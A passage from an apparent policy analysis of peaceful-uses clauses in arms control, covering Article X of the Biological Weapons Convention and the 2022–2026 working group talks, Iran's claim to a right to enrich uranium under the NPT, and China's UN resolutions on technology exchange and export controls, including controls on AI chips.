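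None of the interviewees could name a partnership that had come about through the database. Several with experience on donor delegations knew of no replies to the offers posted there. Countries that wanted help tended to go instead to the Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, which looked for a suitable donor and put the two in touch. Some governments were reluctant to post a request because it would reveal a weakness. Many interviewees said they rarely or never read the Article X reports, and one thought the reports mostly benefited the governments that wrote them.

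Rich countries do run a great deal of laboratory training and disease surveillance through bilateral programmes and health organisations, but most of it never appears in a BWC report. Without those records, both sides can claim what they like about compliance.

In interviews, people from every region broadly supported export controls, more than the speeches in Geneva would suggest. Some from non-aligned countries said the controls made cooperation easier by reassuring suppliers. The complaints were about secrecy and uneven treatment. A delegate from a non-aligned country said that properly applied controls should not hinder legitimate work, but that a government could easily manipulate them to do so.

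Opinions differed more about sanctions, which Cuba, Iran and Venezuela regularly describe as violations of Article X. Several donors cited data showing very few refusals and called the complaints exaggerated. One independent expert described serious obstacles to buying supplies for medical research, including vaccine development. Both accounts can be true, because a company that fears trouble with American regulators may decline an Iranian order, and an order that never reaches a licensing office does not count as a refusal.

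States that think a supplier has wrongly refused them an export already have one formal remedy. Revill and Garzón Maceda point out that they could raise the refusal under Article V of the convention, which provides for parties to consult one another about any problem in applying the treaty. Parties have formally invoked Article V only twice, and neither case was about an export licence. Cuba used it in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia used it in 2022 to allege that American-backed public health laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. In reply to Russia, governments including Australia, Canada and Poland, which belong to the Australia Group and seldom rely on Article X, cited such laboratories as prime examples of cooperation under that article.

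### The bargain of 2022

The parties returned to verification at their ninth review conference in late 2022, after a gap of 21 years. They set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which is open to all parties and decides by consensus. In parallel, they committed to developing states that they would design a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025), a CBW Events conference report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes this commitment as key to getting consensus.

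The mandate also applies the peaceful-uses principle to the negotiation itself. The group must design its measures to support cooperation, research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". No inspection could meet that requirement if it were read literally, since every inspection takes somebody's time. In practice, any delegation can cite the wording to object to a measure before anyone has tried it.

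The planned mechanism would be much weaker than the committee that the non-aligned states sought in the 1990s. The BWC *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Brazilian chairman Frederico Meyer circulated that October, provides for an Advisory Group where all parties could discuss opportunities for cooperation and obstacles to it. A smaller Steering Group would recommend a programme of projects for the Advisory Group to approve. The design builds on an earlier proposal by Canada and the Philippines, in which the Steering Group had 20 members and managed a voluntary fund. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement have kept proposing something closer to the old committee, but most delegations have converged on a body that facilitates projects and does not judge compliance or rule on refused exports.

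Progress even on this has been slow. In December 2024 Meyer proposed that a special conference adopt the Article X mechanism and another for reviewing scientific developments. A single delegation blocked the plan on the second-to-last evening of the session, though many others supported it.

### Verification of which promises?

At the February 2026 session, the United States proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include other prohibitions, which was reasonable because the American proposal would leave out Article III's ban on helping others to make weapons. Others wanted verification of "all provisions of the Convention". CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that delegations use this phrase when they mean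 to include Article X.

The case for including it rests on the same bargain that developing states saw in the CWC, in which they accept inspections in return for access to technology. If inspectors check whether a country has kept its side, its government can reasonably ask who checks whether other countries are providing that access.

But Article X gives an inspector nothing definite to check. If parties had to meet one another's needs, a single unanswered request could put every other party in breach, while almost everyone would pass if they only had to provide some cooperation. A narrower duty, such as reporting refused exports and the reasons for them, would be workable. Amanda Moodie, who has often served on US delegations, suggested in a personal contribution to Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection that Article X reports should include information on these refusals.

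In the October 2025 draft, the chairman tried to contain the dispute by proposing that verification measures be "clearly tied to specific obligations under the Convention" and not harm intellectual property or economic development. The first condition would usefully limit any future inspectorate, because inspectors would have to name the obligation they were checking. It does not settle whether Article X contains obligations specific enough to meet this condition.

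An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. If it promises help with peaceful uses from the start but leaves inspections for later, states can refuse to agree to inspections until they see progress on the help. The NPT and the CWC largely avoided this because the treaties themselves required states to accept inspection.

### What the sessions of 2025 and 2026 decided

The Working Group has so far adopted nothing of substance. In August 2025 it discussed a new rolling text and ended the session with a procedural report. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that the December session was meant to adopt the final report but closed without one. The chairman scheduled an extra session for February 2026. Delegates had agreed on about 60 per cent of the draft when that session began and 75 per cent when it ended. By the end of the August 2026 session they had agreed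 on 93.5 per cent, including text agreed only in informal talks.

These percentages measure the amount of text and are a poor indication of its importance. Delegations have also agreed to each paragraph only provisionally, so they can withdraw their consent if the whole package fails. Most of the text still in dispute concerns the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting of parties, the cooperation fund, and sanctions.

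The August session did make some progress on transfers. India and Norway led small-group talks, and delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions after the two countries rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. This was sensible diplomacy, but it repeated an old compromise without resolving the disagreement. A United Nations transcript of the last afternoon shows how little room was left for agreement. The United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany had negotiated on one side, with Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The draft said the Advisory Group "should" produce a factual report on cooperation, the United States wanted "may", and Iran asked for "will", so delegates left the verb open.

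The fund divided delegations along different lines. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States opposed accepting money from donors that are not parties to the convention, and that no other delegation that spoke in the main debate agreed. The restriction would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands said that without EU money it was unlikely to contribute either. India pointed out that developing states had already given up their demand for compulsory contributions to reach consensus. The United States, the country most sceptical of Article X claims, was therefore delaying voluntary assistance, which donors usually prefer.

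The argument that Article X is blocking verification is stronger today than it would have been in 2001. Delegations now treat cooperation and verification as parts of one package, so a dispute over sanctions can block a text on inspections. CBW Events names two countries, Iran and Russia, as having raised objections in recent sessions. Iran presses Article X claims hardest, while Russia's objections have mostly been about consensus and procedure. The United States has questioned references to legally binding verification. Removing Article X from the talks would therefore eliminate only one of several obstacles.

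The package itself would not create inspections. Under the October 2025 draft, the parties would set up another working group to develop verification measures and report by consensus to the eleventh review conference, due in 2032, so any inspections would be at least six years away. Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and he warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

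UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* confirms the dates of the December meeting, which gives the group five working days to finish. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie writes that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether to pursue the work under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so they would avoid the argument about cooperation. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so investigators would have nothing to examine until someone alleged an attack.

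## 2002–2026: Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium

Iran has relied on a peaceful-uses clause under more pressure than any other country. It signed the NPT on the day the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and it argues that Article IV lets it enrich uranium as long as it does not build a bomb. Other governments have responded with inspections, sanctions, a negotiated settlement and, since June 2025, air strikes.

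### Why enrichment is the hardest case

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent. A plant that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant must remove 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent uranium-235 while keeping all seven. It must remove only 183 more to reach 90 per cent.

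Engineers measure enrichment effort in units of separative work, which account for the uranium-235 that real plants lose in their waste. Splitting F kg of feed into P kg of product and W kg of waste takes P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f) units, where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). If the final waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, making 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units. About 140 of those go into the 30 kg of 3.67 per cent uranium that the plant makes on the way. This assumes that the later steps return their leftover uranium to the start once its uranium-235 content has fallen to the natural level.

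| Enrichment | Atoms left of the first 1,000 | Share of the work for 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3.67% (limit in the 2015 deal) | 191 | 73% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 35 | 92% |
| 60% (Iran from 2021) | 12 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons) | 8 | 100% |

An enrichment plant for civilian purposes also has to be large. Fuelling one big power reactor takes roughly 100,000 units of enrichment work a year. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as the approximate amount needed for a bomb, and producing that much takes about 5,400 units. A plant built for a single reactor could therefore make enough for about 18 bombs a year instead. An inspector can confirm that the plant is making fuel, but it could still be used to make bomb material if the government changed its mind.

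### From a secret plant to the Security Council

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The IAEA confirmed the following year that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities. Iran had a partial defence, because its safeguards arrangements at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Natanz did not have any yet. But the 180-day rule did not cover Iran's unreported import of uranium in 1991 or its tests of centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran.

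Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in late 2003. In a 2004 agreement, the three countries accepted that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation, so Iran could pause enrichment without conceding that it had to. Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005. In September the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 the Board reported the case to the UN Security Council.

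The Board's finding concerned the inspection rules. Goodman notes that the United States went further and concluded that the secret programme was meant to produce weapons, which would violate Article II of the NPT.

In July 2006 the Council demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. Iran refused, and in December the Council repeated the order in Resolution 1737 and added sanctions. The preamble to Resolution 1737 recalls the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy in nearly the same words as Article IV. The Council evidently thought it could acknowledge the right and still order Iran to stop using part of it.

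### How the Council can override a treaty right

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against threats to peace, and Article 41 lets it order measures short of force. UN members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement.

Article 103 matters less for Iran than for suppliers of nuclear equipment. It resolves conflicts between obligations, and the NPT does not oblige anyone to enrich uranium. Iran could obey both the Council and the treaty by leaving its centrifuges switched off, so Article 25 was enough to bind it. Suppliers, however, had undertaken in the NPT to facilitate exchanges of nuclear equipment, and the Council now required them to refuse Iran much of it. Because the Charter prevails over other treaties, their refusal did not break the NPT.

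In a preliminary ruling in 1992, the International Court of Justice similarly found that a Council order to surrender the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing prevailed over the aviation treaty Libya had relied on to resist it. Iran argues that the Council exceeded its powers. The Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, and Resolution 1737 does not expressly declare that Iran's programme threatened the peace. The argument is credible, but no court has a general power to review the Council's decisions. A Council decision would also override a peaceful-uses clause in an AI treaty, provided that none of the five permanent members vetoed the decision.

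Sanctions that governments adopt on their own authority are more open to challenge, because Article 103 does not cover them. American and European sanctions on Iran went well beyond what the Council required. But Article IV is an awkward basis for objecting to them, because the most damaging restrictions were on oil and banking, which the article does not mention.

### What the 2015 deal conceded

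Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The plan barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent and from keeping more than 300 kg of the product, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. That quantity contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's figure for a bomb. The negotiators needed both limits because a low level of enrichment gives little protection if the stockpile can grow.

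The six powers thus accepted an activity that the Council had ordered Iran to stop nine years earlier, without recognising a right to it. The parties wrote that carrying out the deal would let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", but not that this right includes enrichment. They also declared that the terms "should not be considered as setting precedents" for other states or for rights under the NPT. This declaration suited both the United States, which did not want other countries to demand centrifuges because Iran had them, and Iran, which did not want its temporary limits to become the accepted meaning of Article IV.

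Iran probably won this concession more through its growing enrichment capacity than through its legal argument. In the spring of 2006 it was enriching with a single group of 164 centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

The Council endorsed the deal and lifted its earlier sanctions, with an unusual safeguard. If a participant complained that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

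President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 even though Iran was complying with it, as the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz. In *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’* (2026), Pandey interprets this as both a protest and a negotiating tactic. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg at that level. JNS reports that the IAEA considers this potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

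Iran could fairly say that the United States had broken the deal first. That was a reason to stop observing the deal's limits, but it did not give uranium enriched to 60 per cent a peaceful purpose. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. If Pandey is right that the enrichment was a bargaining tactic, its value came from how close the material was to weapons grade, which is hard to reconcile with a clause about peaceful purposes.

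### Air strikes and the return of sanctions

The IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites on 22 June. The Arms Control Association assessed that the strikes halted enrichment to near weapons grade but left Iran with key materials and technologies for a bomb. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, in breach of its safeguards agreement.

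Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that August, and they took effect in late September. Russia and China, which had voted for the original ones, refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. In October, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said Iran had cancelled its latest inspection agreement with the IAEA.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, within 48 hours of Oman's foreign minister saying that talks between Washington and Tehran had made significant progress. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. Less than three weeks later, the NPT's parties met in New York for their review conference.

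### The 2026 review conference and paragraph 15

Iran brought its broadest version of the claim to the conference. In a working paper dated 19 March, it wrote that the parties must uphold the right to nuclear energy "without any condition or discrimination" and that the right covers enrichment and reprocessing. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna added that any measure hampering the full exercise of the right "materially breaches the Treaty". It wanted the conference to explicitly call for an end to such measures.

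The Non-Aligned Movement gave Iran only qualified support. Its paper affirmed each state's sovereign right to set its fuel-cycle policy in accordance with its "rights and obligations under the Treaty". A government can endorse that wording and still think Iran must first satisfy the inspectors.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the central disagreement at the conference was over how the final document should describe Iran. The conference did not break down over Article IV. Early drafts of the document contained long passages on Iran's safeguards violations and on the attacks against its facilities. The conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, cut these to a single paragraph, number 15, which was the only one still in brackets on the last day.

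Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* reproduces the paragraph in full. The paragraph expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance, called for a prompt return to compliance, and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It did not mention enrichment. The last phrase only repeated what Article II requires of Iran and of every other state without nuclear weapons. Iran disliked being the only state the paragraph named. It also disliked that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks, though the draft retained general language on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities.

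The United States insisted that the text name Iran, and Iran refused. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision, so neither government had to block it formally. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage". Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of using the conference to distort reality.

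This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the main cause but adds that other disputes, such as those over North Korea and the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, might also have prevented agreement.

### The June memorandum and the stalemate since

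Less than four weeks later, Iran signed a memorandum containing a sentence very like the one it had rejected in New York. In the Islamabad memorandum, which ended the war on paper, Iran "reaffirms that it shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". This time Iran made the promise in its own name, without any finding of guilt, and the United States promised a great deal in return, including an end to all sanctions on a schedule that the two sides would settle in a final deal (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026).

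The memorandum left the question of enrichment unresolved. The parties agreed to "discuss the issue of enrichment" and other matters relating to Iran's "nuclear needs", a term that let them avoid arguing about rights. They also agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched stockpile on site under IAEA supervision, and would keep its nuclear programme as it was during the negotiations.

They had 60 days to reach a final deal and missed the 17 August deadline. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

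Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian later said that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. The damage is a good reason to delay inspections at those sites, but a weaker excuse for withholding the written report that Iran owes the agency on its nuclear material. Iran is also inconsistent in calling its right to enrich unconditional while attaching conditions to the inspections it agreed to.

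In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran stores its most enriched uranium. The agency asked for prompt access and for design information on a nearby enrichment plant that its inspectors have never seen. Trump had just said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Three days after Trump's statement, an Iranian spokesman said Iran would not suspend or reduce enrichment to get a deal, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

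It is unclear whether Iran is now enriching any uranium. The IAEA said in June that it could not tell, and it still lacks access to the sites. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that negotiations could resume with the June memorandum as a basis if Washington was serious (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

### Each side's best argument

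Iran can support its reading of Article IV with other countries' practice. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enriched uranium without facing sanctions. The treaty's parties, including the United States, also agreed by consensus in 2000 and 2010 to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle.

Iran also has practical reasons not to depend on foreign fuel. In the 1970s it bought a share in an enrichment company based in France but never received any enriched uranium from it. Recent events have strengthened Iran's argument about trust. Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal when the United States left it. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant, and Israel attacked on the day inspectors were due to visit.

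Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, best states the opposing case. Speaking for the United States at that year's review conference, he argued that Article IV does not shield a state from the consequences of breaking the treaty. He listed signs that a civilian programme may be a cover for weapons work, including undeclared plants, secret purchasing networks and a programme that makes much more sense for weapons than for peaceful purposes. Iran's record fits several of these signs, and its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent makes little sense for a country with one power reactor.

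Ford weakened his case by extending it to states that had done nothing wrong. He defended a proposal to sell enrichment equipment only to countries that already had full-scale plants, and said compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination". But a rule that favours existing owners discriminates against everyone else, whatever its merits for security. He also acknowledged that the NPT does not address whether a compliant state has a right to the full fuel cycle.

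Ford's argument is convincing when a state is in breach of its obligations, while Iran's is convincing when a state is in good standing. There is still no agreement on how a state that has broken the rules regains good standing, or who decides when it has. The 2015 deal settled this for Iran by setting a timetable, after which other countries were to treat its nuclear programme like any other country's. Since the deal collapsed, Iran has had no agreed way to regain good standing.

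### The United Arab Emirates' choice

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), across the Gulf from Iran, has the same rights under Article IV, but it agreed in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. In December 2009, the UAE ordered four power reactors from a South Korean consortium. All four were running by 2024, and they supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

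The agreement shows that the treaty allows a state to bind itself not to use an "inalienable" right. That decision was easier for the UAE, which had no centrifuges to dismantle and no dispute with its suppliers. The Emirati negotiators also secured the right to ask for renegotiation if the United States offers a more favourable agreement to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

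That provision may soon matter, because a nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia could take effect in December 2026 unless Congress blocks it. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) criticizes the agreement for not requiring the Additional Protocol, which Washington wants Iran to accept. Iran has consistently said it will not be singled out for restrictions, and the Saudi terms would make that complaint more persuasive.

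### What invoking the clause gained Iran

Article IV brought Iran diplomatic support, though less than Iran's speeches suggest. For two decades the Non-Aligned Movement has defended the right to choose a fuel cycle, and twelve members of the IAEA's Board abstained in 2005 when the Board found Iran in non-compliance. But Russia and China voted for every round of UN sanctions between 2006 and 2010. They now oppose such sanctions, although the clause has not changed and Iran's stockpile is far more dangerous. Their relations with Washington explain the shift better than their reading of the NPT.

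The claim also helped Iran bargain. Its centrifuges put pressure on other governments, and those governments could cite Article IV to present the 2015 compromise as a return to normal treaty membership rather than a reward for defiance. Iran's leaders could defend the limits at home because they had not given up the principle. But a new compromise is now harder, since leaders who have called enrichment an inalienable right for twenty years would find it politically difficult to give it up entirely.

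Article IV did not protect Iran from sanctions, because the Security Council imposed them under the UN Charter and other governments imposed them under their own laws. It did not protect Iran from attack either. Iran says the strikes violated its rights under the NPT, but Article IV contains no rule on the use of force. Iran has a stronger legal complaint under the Charter, which prohibits the use of force against any member state, whether or not it enriches uranium.

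## 2021–2026: China's UN resolutions and the claim's extension to AI

Since 2021 China has asked the UN General Assembly to recognise a right that belongs to every state and covers peaceful technology of any kind. This is much broader than Iran's argument, which rests on one treaty about one technology. The Assembly has adopted four of China's resolutions, the latest in early December 2026, and Chinese officials now connect them with AI.

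The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved China's original draft in November 2021. The draft was the first arms control measure China had proposed at the UN in 30 years, according to Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) lists 26 other sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Kazakhstan.

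### A right to exchange technology

The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) recognises an "inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of goods and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This wording combines two rights that Article IV of the NPT treats separately: the right to develop nuclear energy and the right to take part in exchange.

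The NPT uses "inalienable" to describe what a state may do with technology at home, while the resolution uses it to describe getting technology from other countries, which requires far more of those countries. The right in the resolution also doesn't depend on joining a treaty. It belongs to all states, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT and so have no rights under Article IV. Because the sentence names no technology, it applies to computer chips as well as reactors.

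A government could vote for that sentence and say that the right only restates what the three weapons treaties already contain, since the resolution opens by recalling those treaties and its title refers to international security. That reading would make the right nearly useless to China in its dispute over semiconductors. A vaccine company that wants a fermenter can cite Article X of the BWC, but none of the three treaties deals with computing, so a company that wants advanced chips to train AI models has no equivalent provision to cite.

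SIPRI compared the texts and found that the later versions contained a harsher complaint about export controls but milder demands on supplier groups.

| Resolution | Complaint about export restrictions | What supplier groups should be | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76/234 (2021) | "undue restrictions" persist | "transparent and open to participation by all States" | 78 |
| 77/96 (2022) | "undue restrictions" persist | The same | 94 |
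| 79/80 (2024) | "undue and increasing restrictions", in particular "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" | "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" | 105 |

China had its own reasons to want open membership. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but its applications to the other three main groups stalled because members still worried about its record on proliferation. Under the 2021 text, supplier groups would also have had to impose no restrictions on technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. No exporter could have accepted that literally, and in 2024 the drafters changed the wording to "no undue restrictions".

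Other edits in the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) broadened the claim. The 2021 complaint was about exports to developing countries, while the 2024 one is about exports to "Member States, especially developing countries", which includes Russia, under heavy Western trade restrictions since 2022. The edits also cut "in accordance with relevant international obligations" from the end of the sentence on the inalienable right. The legal effect is small, since the resolution still warns against abusing the right for proliferation and tells states to respect their non-proliferation duties. But diplomats tend to quote one sentence at a time, and this one no longer contains a condition.

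The first numbered paragraph, which barely changed between 2021 and 2024, urges states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". The phrase comes almost word for word from Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which adds "under this Convention" and so refers to a definite set of duties. The resolutions omit those words and, as recommendations, create no obligations themselves, so a complaining state has to find the obligation elsewhere. For nuclear, biological and chemical goods, it can look to the three treaties. For chips, the most likely source is trade law, and China has requested consultations with the United States under the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure.

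### The American chip controls

Many governments and commentators regard the resolutions as an attempt to discredit American export controls on China. In June 2026 SIPRI traced these controls to 2018. Since that year, the United States has restricted a widening range of advanced semiconductors and, later, quantum computers and related technologies, both to keep its technology out of Chinese weapons and to preserve its technological lead.

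Under President Biden, US export restrictions often went beyond what the supplier groups had agreed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers the restricted goods, was founded in 1996 to coordinate controls on conventional arms and related dual-use items. It has no parent treaty like the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so an importing state cannot accuse its members of breaking a peaceful-uses clause in one.

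Washington's security argument leaves very little room for peaceful use. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to let its armed forces benefit from advances in civilian industry. American officials say they must therefore treat every export to China as a potential transfer to its defence industry. The worry is reasonable for chips, which a buyer can move from a commercial data centre to a military one without altering them. But if an exporter assumes that every civilian buyer may be a military one, no Chinese company can show that its purpose is peaceful, and a clause that protects peaceful purposes would protect nothing in China.

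The other aim, staying ahead of a competitor, is harder to defend as arms control because it is not the same as stopping the spread of a weapon. President Trump's administration kept or expanded the earlier controls, but made that defence harder still by using them as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. If Washington will relax a restriction in return for a trade concession, other governments will doubt that security ever required it.

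The same administration has shown less interest in coordinating controls with other suppliers. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. Members of Congress from both parties have since introduced the MATCH Act, under which the United States would work with partner countries to apply U.S. restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. Some American observers think this would probably fail unless Washington resumes negotiations with them.

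### Who changed sides

In 2024, more than half of the UN's 193 members voted for China's text for the first time. Fifteen states voted in favour that had not done so in 2022. Only two of them, Liberia and Nauru, had previously voted against. Botswana, Brazil, Colombia, Madagascar, the Maldives, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Seychelles had abstained, while Azerbaijan, Cabo Verde, Comoros, Guinea, Somalia and Zambia had registered no vote. China also lost four of its 2022 votes, as Côte d'Ivoire abstained and the Central African Republic, El Salvador and Papua New Guinea did not vote.

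Some of this movement reflects China's hard work to win support more than it reflects conviction. Getting a friendly delegation to vote is easier than changing an opponent's mind, but even friendly delegations did not always vote. According to a committee report to the UN General Assembly, the Central African Republic joined the sponsors of the 2024 draft but later failed to vote on it.

Brazil's change matters more, because it moved from abstaining to voting in favour just after chairing both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, the group for missiles and related goods. South Africa, which took over as chair of the nuclear group, had supported all three resolutions, as had Russia and Kazakhstan. Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. Governments that help to write the control lists thus voted on both sides, and the 105 countries in favour do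 not necessarily want the supplier groups abolished. SIPRI thinks many of them were angrier about national controls and sanctions by the United States, the European Union and other Western states than about the groups' lists.

In 2022 Chinese diplomats left open the possibility of replacing the supplier groups. The groups were not replaced, and China has continued to work inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. SIPRI found few signs that the resolutions had disturbed the work of any group. Russia has done much more damage by vetoing additions to the control lists of the three groups it belongs to.

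The votes have probably influenced how suppliers talk. Chairs of the nuclear group now stress the effect of controls on industrial development, and the European Union has organised events at the UN about technology transfer. A greater danger for suppliers is that governments outside the groups could stop copying the control lists into their own law. Many states that voted for the resolutions or abstained have copied the lists until now, with training from Western governments, but the groups cannot compel them to continue.

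### Do export controls hold countries back?

Western governments reply that the supplier groups benefit everyone because anyone can use their lists and guidelines. Suppliers have also long argued that controls build trust. Some governments add that nobody has shown that export controls measurably affect development. They cite studies that found a positive correlation between adopting export controls and participating in high-technology and dual-use trade.

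That correlation only weakly supports their conclusion. A country with a growing electronics industry has more reason to adopt export controls, and more officials able to run them, so the trade may well come before the controls. The studies also relate trade to a country's own controls on what it sells, while developing states are complaining about other countries' controls on what they want to buy. A country could adopt a model licensing system, gain some trust by it, and still have a particular supplier refuse its orders.

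In the Assembly's 2024 debates, delegates argued mostly about how much trade falls under export controls and how many licences governments issue and refuse. These totals are a poor measure of the effect on the countries that feel the restrictions most. If a government receives 1,000 applications in a year and refuses ten, its overall refusal rate is 1 per cent. But if all ten refusals concern one country, whose companies' orders accounted for twenty of the applications, the rate for that country is 50 per cent. The totals also exclude orders that sellers turn down without applying for a licence, and they do not show how long successful applicants waited.

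The complaining states have gaps in their case too. SIPRI cites recent analyses that found supplier restrictions were one obstacle among many, and that sanctions often mattered more than export controls. A laboratory may lack money or trained staff, or a bank may refuse to handle its payment. Ending the Australia Group would solve none of these problems. Routine licensing probably hinders most developing countries little and a few targeted countries a great deal, but nobody can establish this from totals that combine both groups.

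The claim that export controls do little harm to development does not fit the American chip controls, which are meant to preserve a technological lead. If they succeed, they slow other countries' progress. The United States may have good reasons to want that, but it cannot then say that its controls have no effect on development.

### What China does with its own exports

Some of the clearest evidence that export controls can disrupt civilian industry comes from China's own controls. In a 2025 survey, European importers of Chinese goods complained of long waits and unclear procedures. Other companies objected to how much information the Chinese Commerce Ministry demanded, which in some cases included photographs of their production lines. SIPRI reported in April 2026 that the licensing requirement sometimes amounted to a ban.

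China passed a comprehensive Export Control Law in 2020, a year before its first UN resolution. Under the law, China claims authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods or sell products containing controlled Chinese parts. Until then only the United States had asserted such a power, and China had strongly criticised it. Since 2023 China has also required export licences for a growing list of critical materials, including rare earths, and for the technology to process them. The list goes well beyond the supplier groups' lists and includes materials that other governments do not generally consider dual-use.

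China has used these powers in political disputes:

- In December 2024, the month in which the Assembly adopted its third resolution, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.
- In October 2025, at the height of the trade dispute with Washington, it extended its controls on some critical materials to foreign re-exporters. It suspended the measure for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping reached an agreement.
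- In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, it banned exports of dual-use items and critical materials to military users in Japan.
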